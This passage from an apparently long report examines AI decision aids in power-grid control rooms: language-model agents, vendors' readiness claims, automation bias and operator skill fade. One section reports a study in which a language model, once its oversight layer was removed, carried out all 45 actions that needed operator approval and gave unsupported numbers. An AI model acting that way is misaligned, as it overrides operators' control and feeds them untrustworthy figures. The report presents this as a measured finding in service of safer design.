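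An earlier study found a similar problem among pilots. Those who saw how confident a tool was in its icing advice followed it less blindly, but many rejected all low-confidence advice. If a tool is right 60 percent of the time when it reports low confidence, an operator who always picks the other of two plans will pick the worse one 60 percent of the time. A low-confidence warning is more useful as a signal to run a simulation, which is the purpose of RTE's 35 minutes.

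### Language models that run established simulators

Language models now entering control-room research can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one, and they sometimes invent numbers. Two designs from 2026 therefore leave the calculations to conventional software. The operator asks a question in ordinary language, the model selects a program and fills in its settings, and the program computes the answer.

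*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes such a design at RTE. It connects language models to pypowsybl, an open-source simulator the company already uses. One model drafts a plan for the study, the user approves it, and one or more other models carry out the steps. The system can also export the study as a short program, so an engineer can inspect it and run it again without the language model. In early tests on standard networks and on RTE's own grids, the system completed a multi-step contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it makes mistakes.

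*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) provides such measurements for a system that works on a model of the Greek transmission grid. A layer of ordinary software sits between the language model and the grid programs. It allows only approved tools, limits the number of steps and blocks any action with outside effects until the operator approves it. It also copies every number in an answer directly from a program's results, with its unit and time.

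These rules held in all 590 runs of the main test, which repeated 118 tasks five times. They also held with three other language models. Mylonas and colleagues then removed the extra layer and ran the same tasks three times. Without it, the language model carried out all 45 requests that should have needed approval, and only 39 percent of its answers contained numbers that the programs' results supported. The layer therefore keeps invented numbers, arithmetic mistakes and unapproved actions from reaching the operator or the grid.

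It cannot ensure that the model uses the right source and settings. In 11 of 310 runs that tested ordinary functions, the model used the wrong ones, although every number it returned was genuine. Five times it used a similar but incorrect dataset, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand. It used the wrong hour three times, the wrong day twice and the wrong number of notifications once.

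In the earlier example, a wrong hour could hide the overload. If the operator asks about line A at six o'clock and the model runs the study for five, the simulator might correctly report a load of 96 percent. At the rate in the test, an operator who asked 50 such questions in a shift would get almost two wrong answers. Each answer shows its source and time, so the operator could notice the mistake, but only by reading the labels as well as the number.

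Requiring the operator's approval has a similar weakness. In three runs, the operator named two lines in the request, but the model's proposal included only one. The software correctly waited for approval, but a busy operator might have approved the incomplete proposal.

Other mistakes would be harder to spot from a label. The model might run an ordinary power flow when the question required contingency analysis, and correctly report that no line is overloaded. It might also choose a program that computes only the grid's settled state when the danger is a voltage collapse before the grid settles. Summaries can mislead too, because RTE's design filters and combines large results to fit the language model's input. The details remain available, but an operator has to know to ask for them.

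Some of these errors have fairly simple remedies. Mylonas and colleagues plan to keep a list of data sources that are easy to confuse and have the software prompt the operator to specify which one they mean. A control room could also require the system to display a one-line description of each study before running it, for example "contingency analysis, today 18:00, substation split". The operator could check that line in a few seconds, but it is unclear whether operators would keep reading it. Mylonas and colleagues intend to test in a simulated control room whether operators notice answers from the wrong source.

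### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

Explanations could do harm if they make operators more willing to accept all advice, including bad advice. Marot and colleagues warned in 2020 that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise. Several experiments support part of this concern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier studies in which more transparency made people more inclined to agree with a decision aid. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. In a third study, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling the two apart.

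Whether more agreement is harmful depends on how serious the resulting mistakes are. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 75 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the operator accepts 70 right ones and 13 wrong ones. Counting both right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected, correct decisions rise from 75 to 82, so the explanations would look like a success in an experiment that measures accuracy.

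In the terms used earlier, the operator gains B ten more times and loses L three more times, so the explanations help only if L is less than about 3.3 times B. They would be worthwhile for a switch that the operator can easily reverse. But if the advice is to cut off customers on a calm day, with L at 50 and B at 1, the extra gains total 10 and the extra losses total 150.

The experiment with 131 students is evidence for transparency. When the display showed more of the aid's reasoning, the students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less workload. They also trusted the aid more, but in this case the extra trust came with better decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) similarly found that, in a simulated task about avoiding collisions at sea, people who learned in advance which factors an imperfect aid considered followed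 it more often and performed better.

These results mainly support explanations that operators can check against other information. In the student experiment, the more transparent display showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how they would affect both vehicles. Students could check this against the map and the alerts, which listed the same factors. A fluent paragraph in favour of the recommended vehicle would have given them much less to check. In the grid example, a useful explanation would show the loads on lines A and B before and after the split, and name the failure that would cause the most trouble.

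Even good explanations take time to read. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment with a similar task in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. More transparency helped them use the advice accurately, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. For grid emergencies, it would be better to simulate likely plans in advance, or to have the software run contingency analysis on every plan and withhold any that fail.

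None of this evidence shows how licensed grid operators respond to a bad plan that is explained well. A company could test this in simulator training by including some plans that relieve one line but would overload another after a single failure. Some operators would see only the explanation, some only the simulation results, and some both. The company could then count how many bad plans each group approved and how many good ones it rejected.

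## Vendors' claims of readiness

A readiness claim is a vendor's or developer's statement that a tool is fit for operational use. A utility has usually chosen a tool, largely because of what the vendor said about it, before it writes criteria for a trial. Operators hear readiness claims too, often before they have seen the tool make a recommendation. "Ready" may refer to a stage of development, a passed test, a certificate, an existing customer or a benchmark score, and these are evidence for different things.

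### What "ready" can mean

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a realistic test environment. At level 7, it has worked in an operational environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. The levels don't specify an error rate, and a tool can reach level 9 at a utility whose lines are very different from the buyer's.

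*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, gives grid companies a simpler scale that sorts uses of AI into "Ready Now", "Emerging" and "Future State". Ready Now means that several utilities have deployed commercial products and report measurable benefits. Future State means that there are no significant deployments yet and wide adoption is probably more than three to five years away. The ratings apply to types of tool, so a bad product can belong to a Ready Now category. They also don't measure how much harm an error could do. Software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and car chargers is rated Ready Now, but its errors could have serious consequences.

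The ratings depend on how broadly each category is drawn. Jones and colleagues place automatic rerouting of power around faults in Future State, as part of "autonomous grid control", although FLISR programs have done this for decades. The rating presumably refers to AI that also changes protection settings in real time. They also place language models that recommend actions to control-room operators in Future State, but group these with fully autonomous systems and cite the lack of human oversight as the reason for the highest consequence rating. A vendor could fairly object that this reason does not apply to a tool that only gives advice.

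In a factory acceptance test, the vendor demonstrates before delivery that a particular product meets an agreed list of requirements, usually with simulated inputs. A site acceptance test repeats this after installation, on the buyer's own network and equipment. Passing shows that the system met the listed requirements that day. If the list requires only that the system produce a switching plan within 30 seconds, a fast but bad plan passes. Even if the list requires correct plans, 20 correct plans out of 20 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

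A certificate shows that a product or its maker met some standard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The guidance warns that current international AI standards are mostly suited to ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. A certificate for information security is therefore no evidence that a tool's switching advice is sound.

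Vendors choose their reference customers, so a reference shows only that somebody runs the product and is willing to praise it. If 5 of a vendor's 50 customers are delighted and 20 have stopped using the product, a buyer may hear only from the 5. Buyers do better to ask for the full customer list, including former customers, and to talk to the operators as well as the executive who signed the contract.

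Benchmark scores let buyers easily compare products on the same questions. They help rule out weak products, but the questions may not resemble the buyer's work.

### From the claim to the purchase

Suppose a vendor reports that its FLISR program chose a correct switching plan in 98 percent of test cases. A utility that expects the same rate on its own lines is assuming, among other things, that the vendor will deliver the same product it tested. The test may have used a larger language model, a faster server or data an engineer had cleaned by hand.

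The utility also assumes that the test conditions resembled those at its own site. The program might get 99 percent of simple faults and 94 percent of complicated ones right. If 80 percent of the test faults were simple, its overall score is 98 percent. On a network where only 30 percent are simple, the same program scores 95.5 percent, so it makes mistakes more than twice as often.

The vendor's measure of success may also differ from the utility's. The vendor may count a plan as correct if it overloads no line, but the utility may care more about whether the plan endangers crews or takes ten minutes to compute. Finally, the utility assumes that updates will not change the result, which is especially doubtful when the vendor retrains the tool every month.

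If these four assumptions are independent, a buyer who is 90 percent sure of each should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true. Many buyers would probably feel more confident than that, because each assumption looks reasonable on its own.

How much to believe a vendor's claim that its tool is ready depends partly on what the vendor would lose if the claim were wrong. Suppose a vendor earns $1 million from a sale but must pay $3 million if the tool fails an agreed test in its first year. A good tool has a 5 percent chance of failing and a poor one 60 percent. The vendor of the good tool expects to make $850,000, while the vendor of the poor one expects to lose $800,000 and would do better not to offer those terms. Without the penalty, both vendors would make the same claim and earn the same $1 million.

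Penalties have limits. No software company could pay for a regional blackout, and a small vendor with a good product may be unable to risk $3 million. A penalty also gives the vendor a reason to argue about what counts as a failure, so the contract has to define the test precisely.

### Southern Company's 20 templates

Southern Company, which owned four utilities in the south-eastern United States, could not assume that a vendor's test resembled its own sites. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, vendors first offered Southern two or three feeder templates, which are standard patterns for automating a distribution line, but Southern needed 20 because its lines were laid out in so many ways.

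This does not show that the vendors made false claims. The department reports only that the standard templates were "not always optimal" for Southern's lines and gives no error rates. But a program could have worked perfectly on all the vendors' templates without having been tested on most of Southern's layouts.

More templates also require more testing. If 300 clean operations are spread evenly over three templates, each template has 100, and its failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. With 20 templates, each has only 15, and its failure rate could be as high as 18 percent. Engineers can combine results from templates that share the same logic, but not for faults that arise from a particular layout.

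Georgia Power, one of Southern's utilities, could run such tests on its own simulator. The simulator imitated the messages that field equipment sends in DNP, a standard protocol for communication between substations and control centres. By 2014 the company had 100 self-healing schemes covering more than 250 lines and 360,000 customers, so testing them all in the field would have been slow. Because the simulator was separate from the vendors' software, staff could test the delivered version on scenarios the vendors had not chosen. They could also have repeated the same scenarios after each update, but the department does not report whether they did.

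The simulator would probably have missed gaps in radio coverage like NSTAR's. CenterPoint worked closely with its vendors through quality checks and commissioning, when staff put new equipment into service. The department credits this cooperation with reducing misunderstandings and oversights and getting field devices to work together sooner. A utility can work closely with a vendor and still test independently, as long as the vendor does not choose the test cases.

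### When outsiders checked a hospital model

Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold American hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an outside check of Epic's accuracy figures, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

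Epic had reported that its sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67 percent. It flagged 6,971 stays, and only 12 percent of those involved sepsis.

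Epic replied that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. That may be a fair defence of the software, but it weakens the original claim, because a buyer who skips the tuning does not have the product that Epic's figures apply to. The study also covered only one health system, Michigan's, and the model may have done better elsewhere. The most useful lesson for buyers in other industries is that a list of reference customers does not show how well a product works. Epic could have named hundreds of hospitals that used the model, and buyers still would not have known how many cases it missed.

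### Two claims and their evidence

EPRI (2026) makes an unusually strong claim for aLLarMa, its program for questions about grid alarms, stating that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations", which are plausible but invented answers from a language model. EPRI attributes this to a design that keeps operational data separate from the model. Good design can prevent many such errors, but even the well-guarded system tested on the Greek grid model sometimes returned real numbers from the wrong dataset or hour.

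Whether aLLarMa eliminates hallucinations therefore depends partly on what counts as one. The program also writes explanations, and an explanation can misstate a cause even when every number in it is right. No finite test can show that errors are impossible, but a buyer needs to know at least which errors EPRI looked for, how many questions it asked and how many answers were wrong. An operator who believes that aLLarMa eliminates hallucinations has little reason to check the labels on an answer, where the remaining errors would appear.

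Financial claims are even harder to test. DNV, a Norwegian company that sells both software and certification, presented its grid maintenance product Cascade at EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). DNV claimed that Cascade's approach would reduce unplanned outages and cut operating and maintenance costs by 20 to 25 percent. It also claimed that leading utilities were cutting these costs by "up to 25%", which would be true even if one utility saved 25 percent and the rest saved 2 percent.

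DNV tested a prototype of its new AI search assistant, Speak Easy, with staff from several utilities during a five-day design exercise. Most preferred it to the ordinary menus and found it faster, and DNV reported that "scepticism transformed to enthusiasm". This is reasonable evidence that the assistant is easy to use, but not that its answers are correct or that it reduces outages. To assess the claimed savings, a buyer would need to know which utilities achieved them, what they spent before and what else they changed. Although DNV calls itself a trusted third party, it cannot act as one when evaluating its own software.

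### What vendors cannot prove alone

Vendors can reasonably object to demands for better evidence, because the best test data are their customers' records, which utilities have good reasons not to release. CISA advises operators to limit vendors' use of operational data and to protect network diagrams especially carefully, since attackers could use them. A vendor that respects these limits cannot easily find out how its tool performs on a real network before it has a customer there.

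Public data are still a poor substitute. The engineering association IEEE is running a competition for better datasets to train power-system AI, partly because existing ones are often poorly documented. The $10,000 in total prize money is unlikely to persuade a utility to spend months preparing its outage records and clearing them for release.

Buyers also ask for proof that can only come from deployment. Cognito defines a type of tool as Ready Now once several utilities have used it. If every utility waits for that rating, none will provide the evidence for it. The first customers take a larger risk, so it seems fair for them to pay less or get stronger guarantees.

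Failures are not always the vendor's fault. Jones and colleagues cite a finding from several industries that 95 percent of organisations get little or no measurable return on AI, and attribute most failures to a poor match between the technology and the organisation's needs and capabilities. They also describe an unnamed utility that wanted to use AI to plan power-plant outages. Before building anything, it discovered two problems that a vendor's test could not have revealed: its data were scattered over several systems in inconsistent formats, and its company agreements did not allow the ChatGPT-based design it had planned.

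Vendors can get around the data problem by installing the program on the utility's premises, where staff run it on past faults and give the vendor only the scores and descriptions of its mistakes. Several utilities could agree on a common format for these results. EPRI's consortium has taken a step in this direction with separate surveys for utilities and technology providers about the same uses of AI, which could show where their accounts differ.

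### EPRI's questions for language models

A shared benchmark can give buyers some evidence that vendors did not produce. For EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), 94 experts wrote and reviewed questions in 35 areas of power-system work. Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs* reports a total of more than 2,100 questions. EPRI first used multiple-choice questions, then allowed models to search the web, and finally asked for short written answers. It gave harder questions more weight, ran each model three times, and reported the median score.

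| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Written answers with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

The models' ranking depended on the measure used. Grok 4 scored highest on multiple choice without web search and lowest on written answers. A buyer who had seen only the multiple-choice scores could have picked the weakest of the four models for an operator who asks questions in ordinary language. Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options, a model that knew 84 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88 percent. On the expert-level questions, the top models' written answers scored only 46 to 71 percent.

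The models in this test are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* adds results as new models appear. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can answer such questions. A control-room tool must also find the right reading among thousands, detect when a reading is out of date and present the answer in time. EPRI plans to measure accuracy, trust and effects on operations in pilots at member utilities.

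EPRI also intends to compare its own AI products with general-purpose models, so it would be testing products it developed. An outside group should write or at least select the questions for that comparison and keep them secret until the test.

### Questions to ask before buying

Cognito helps a utility decide what it needs and whether it could manage an AI tool. Staff describe the problem, choose a use of AI from the catalogue, assess the risks, and check that they have the data, money and people. They then decide whether to build, buy or find a partner, and choose safeguards. The web version, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, produces a report that the utility can use to request proposals from vendors.

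The framework mostly assesses the buyer. It includes questions about how the contract covers the vendor's performance and how the utility will test updates, but no test of the product itself, so a utility could complete every worksheet honestly and still buy a bad program.

The workbook's risk score can understate safety risks. Staff rate nine kinds of consequence from 0 to 5 and add up the ratings, and a total of 15 or less counts as low risk. A tool that could kill a line worker might score 5 for safety, 5 for reputation, 3 for cost and 0 for everything else. Its total of 13 would count as low risk, so it would not need the deeper analysis that the workbook requires only for medium and high risks. It would be safer to require that analysis whenever the safety score is high.

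In its guidance, CISA first asks whether an established tool without AI would do the job. If not, it advises operators to test the AI on equipment built for testing, then on a more realistic system that is still separate from the real process, and only then in production. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, which is hard to reconcile with a vendor's claim that such a model is ready to run emergency switching alone.

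CISA illustrates its advice with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and requires that false alarms be "rare". Unlike the other two targets, "rare" is too vague to check. A contract could allow, for example, two false alarms per generator a year. It should also limit missed failures, because a vendor could otherwise meet the false-alarm requirement with software that almost never issues a warning.

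### Terms for the contract

Buyers can use the contract to turn assumptions into obligations. CISA recommends that vendors disclose how their products use AI and where the models run, and that they tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. It also recommends that operators control when AI features are on and ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The table combines these recommendations with terms that follow from the assumptions above.

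| Problem | Term that would address it |
|---|---|
| The vendor delivers a different version from the one it tested | The contract names the version and the AI model inside it |
| The tool does worse on the buyer's network | The last payment depends on a test with the buyer's past faults |
| A good average hides costly errors | Misses, false alarms and bad plans have separate limits |
| An update changes the tool's behaviour | The buyer can test it first, refuse it and return to the old version |
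| Another customer discovers a fault | The vendor must warn every customer by a set deadline |
| The tool fails or loses its connection | Ordinary automation or manual control takes over |

The right to refuse updates is little use if the vendor stops supporting the old version a month later, so the contract should also state how long support will last. Security fixes need a faster process than other updates, and ideally they should not change the model's behaviour.

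CISA also wants operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. A utility could review plans in batches of 50 and switch the tool off if more than three are bad. A tool with a true error rate of 2 percent would exceed that limit by chance in about 2 percent of batches. If its error rate rose to 10 percent, it would exceed the limit in about 75 percent of them. With a stricter limit, the utility would catch the decline sooner but would also switch off a good tool more often. Under either limit, the utility needs to budget for people to judge the plans.

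### What AI laboratories' terms allow

Many vendors build their products on models from a few AI laboratories, whose terms may restrict what those products can do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure, though OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. A tool that proposes switching plans for an operator to approve would seem to comply, but one that restores power by itself in under a minute would seem to need an exception, since nobody could review its plan in time.

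Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect from 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, distinguishes more explicitly between advice and physical action. It bans uses that help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not ban the industry from using the models. Extra rules apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by controlling high-voltage circuits or industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. Something independent of the model must also enforce limits such as maximum voltage.

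These rules do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands first, or if the model only monitors equipment. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations, which covers areas such as medicine, law and credit, also leaves out advice to grid operators. The strictest requirements therefore start to apply roughly when a tool moves from acknowledgement mode to automatic mode. They are sensible for a grid, but a "safe state" is harder to define for a grid than for a robot arm. If a FLISR program stops halfway, with the damaged section isolated and the tie switch still open, customers stay without power but nothing else has to go wrong. If a voltage control program stops adjusting while demand is rising, however, its last setting may soon be unsafe.

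Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* requires human supervision for automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights in high-risk domains. Its examples of such domains include employment, healthcare and housing, but not power or transport. It separately prohibits disrupting other people's infrastructure.

These terms set conditions of use and leave the customer responsible for meeting them, but they are not evidence of how well a model works. They still matter for readiness claims, because a vendor may advertise full automation that its own supplier does not permit. A buyer should ask which model the product uses and get written confirmation that the intended use is allowed. Terms can also change quickly. OpenAI published its latest revision on 21 October, 30 days before it took effect, and few utilities could replace a control-room tool in that time.

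### How a claim affects the trial

Readiness claims can weaken oversight by making local tests seem unnecessary. Suppose a utility plans to watch 300 switching plans before it lets a tool act alone, but managers cut the trial to 30 because the vendor points to 1,000 clean operations at another company. The combined evidence limits the failure rate to about 0.3 percent if the other company's record fully applies, but the utility's own 30 cases limit it only to almost 10 percent if that record does not apply at all. The managers' decision depends on how similar the two networks are, and the shorter trial gives them less chance to find out.

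A certificate can cause the same kind of harm when staff accept it in place of testing the tool in storms or on lines with a lot of solar power. People who are behind schedule have a strong reason to do so, and they can cite the certificate to defend their decision if the tool later fails.

Engineers and operators can check a vendor's claim of readiness if it is precise. For example, a vendor might state that version 4.2 of its program works on power lines with up to four sections, when readings are less than ten seconds old and solar panels supply less than 30 percent of demand. It might also promise that no more than one plan in 200 will overload a line within those limits, and that the program will offer no plan outside them. Engineers would then know what to test, and would need about 600 test cases without an overload to confirm the error rate with 95 percent confidence. Operators would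 know when to expect no help, and could report any plan offered outside the limits as a fault.

Vendors may fear that stating their product's limits will make it look worse than a rival's that promises to work everywhere. Buyers can remove that fear by asking every bidder to state its product's limits. They should also count how many of their own faults from the past year fell within each product's limits, because a tool that is very accurate but covers only a tenth of the faults may not be worth installing.

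## Human checking after a tool is trusted

Companies often justify relying on an automated tool by pointing out that a person is still in charge. How much safety that person adds depends on what happens when the tool is wrong. Suppose a trusted tool produces 100 bad switching plans over several years. Operators notice a problem with 60 of them and still have time to act in 50 of those cases. They have the skill to find a better plan in 45 cases and the authority to use it in all 45, but they are willing to overrule the tool in only 40, so they stop 40 of the 100 bad plans.

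Each step in this example can fail on its own, and improving one does little if another is weak. If training gave operators the skill to solve all 50 cases that reached them in time, they would stop about four more bad plans. If they noticed all 100 errors and nothing else changed, they would stop about 27 more.

Operators' authority to overrule a tool is usually the easiest premise to confirm in a control room. ERCOT's operators, for example, can cut off customers without asking anyone. Willingness is harder to judge. An operator who overrules good advice may have to defend that decision alone, while one who follows bad advice can blame the tool. But operators can also be too willing to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

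The time available for checking depends partly on the tool's mode. In automatic mode, a FLISR program can restore power in under a minute, so nobody can review its plan first. Even several minutes may be too short for someone who has not been following events. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency does not have that time. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

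### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated tool less than its real error rate warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to use a tool's output in place of other available information. It can cause omission errors, such as missing an overload because the tool gave no warning, and commission errors, such as approving a bad plan even though a meter on the same screen contradicts it.

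This definition of complacency avoids part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the word, because an investigator can count an operator's checks without guessing at a state of mind. But the investigator also has to work out how much checking the tool warrants. Suppose a check finds every error, the effort of checking is 0.2 on the scale used earlier, and the harm from following wrong advice is 50. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each check prevents an average harm of 2.5 and is well worth making. If one in 500 is wrong, a check prevents an average harm of only 0.1, which is less than the effort it takes, so skipping it is reasonable. If wrong advice could black out a city, a harm of 1,000, each check prevents an average harm of 2 even with the better tool, and an operator who skips it is complacent.

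Operators get little practice at catching a tool's errors when it rarely makes them. Suppose each operator handles 60 recommendations a year. If one in 20 is wrong, each operator sees three errors a year and soon learns what they look like. If one in 500 is wrong, each operator sees an error about once every eight years, and some would change jobs before seeing any.

Watching more carefully is not a realistic remedy. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge therefore concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working. Requiring operators to log readings does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers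 without noticing what they are.

A person cannot check some decisions as they happen. A computer may weigh more factors than any operator can, and do it faster, which may be why the company bought it. Bainbridge argues that the operator can then judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is doubtful that it is good enough to assess the result. A simulator can help grid operators check a plan, because confirming that the plan overloads no line is much easier than finding the best plan among thousands.

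A more accurate tool can improve safety even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and operators catch 80 percent of its errors, one recommendation in 100 is an uncaught error. If its replacement is wrong 0.2 percent of the time and operators catch only 20 percent of its errors, fewer than two recommendations in 1,000 are uncaught errors. The company is safer with the new tool, but if it assumes that operators still catch 80 percent of errors, it will have four times as many uncaught errors as it expects. That could matter a great deal when managers decide how much authority to give the tool.

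### Skills that fade without use

An operator who notices an error still needs to know what to do about it. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual.

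Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Control rooms could face the same problem with restoration plans. An operator who wrote them by hand for 15 years can probably spot a strange one, but a recruit who has only approved a tool's plans may have nothing to compare it with.

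Evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills may fade sooner than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and basic aircraft control were mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. Power-system operators use few fine motor skills, so thinking skills are more relevant to them. The result also suggests that operators would not get enough practice from a short session of moving switches that someone else had chosen.

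Written procedures cannot cover every event, so they cannot fully replace these skills. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that human factors research tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is indispensable. If operators are there partly to handle what nobody anticipated, a company needs to let them practise solving unfamiliar problems. By this reasoning, the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, may require the most spending on training.

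### The dispute over degree of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs, from gathering information to acting. An alarm list has a low degree of automation, a program that recommends a switching plan has a higher one, and a program that carries out the plan has the highest. Researchers disagree about whether a higher degree makes people perform worse when the automation fails.

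The main evidence on how automation affects people's performance when it fails is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had a lower workload in routine conditions, but they performed worse and were less aware of the situation when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Few of the studies involved professional operators in complex, realistic settings.

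In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out test procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, although it had been predicted to decline. The predicted changes in workload and in performance when something failed did not occur. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

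Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. Their most important objection was that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults should help them manage a stuck valve, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the tool stops or recommends a wrong step.

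Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Its measure of awareness depended on whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference. For example, if the same eight crews used two tools, a comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were larger than its typical variation from crew to crew.

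The crews' own ratings give some support to the lumberjack effect, since crews reported more difficulty with feeling out of the loop as automation increased. In a reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens and colleagues argued that the pair had given these ratings too little weight and had criticised the methods of studies that supported the effect but not of those that contradicted it. Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result.

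A French experiment in 2002 partly answers the objection about routine performance. In slides from 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning report that participants carried out routine work more efficiently with automated procedures and did no worse when something failed. But most participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics also suggest that only about six people took part, so the finding of no harm is weak.

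*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which students tracked vessels from a simulated submarine. Late in the task, the automation itself either stopped or gave incorrect advice. Students who had worked with a high degree of automation could still take over, and were no worse at it than those who had worked with a low degree. This is evidence against a large trade-off in every task. But the students had used the automation only briefly, so they could not have lost skills as operators might over several years.

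The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect trouble when a tool fails, but it is not a good basis for predicting how much trouble a particular control room will have. Jamieson and Skraaning's result may still apply to the many storms in which the grid fails but the restoration software works. To learn about the more worrying case, in which the software itself fails, a utility would have to make it fail in a simulator while its own operators were using it.

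### The alarm system that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio relied for more than an hour on an alarm system that had stopped working. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

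The blackout began on the grid of FirstEnergy, an Akron company. The company's alarm program gave operators visual and audible signals of events on the grid, according to IT World Canada. The program stopped at 14:14 without notifying anyone.

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators saw |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stops | No message about the failure |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line trips and reconnects | No alarm |
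| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main computer running the alarms fails, then its backup | Slower screens, but no warning that the alarms are dead |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails after touching a tree | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails | No alarm |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | The wider grid is beyond their control |

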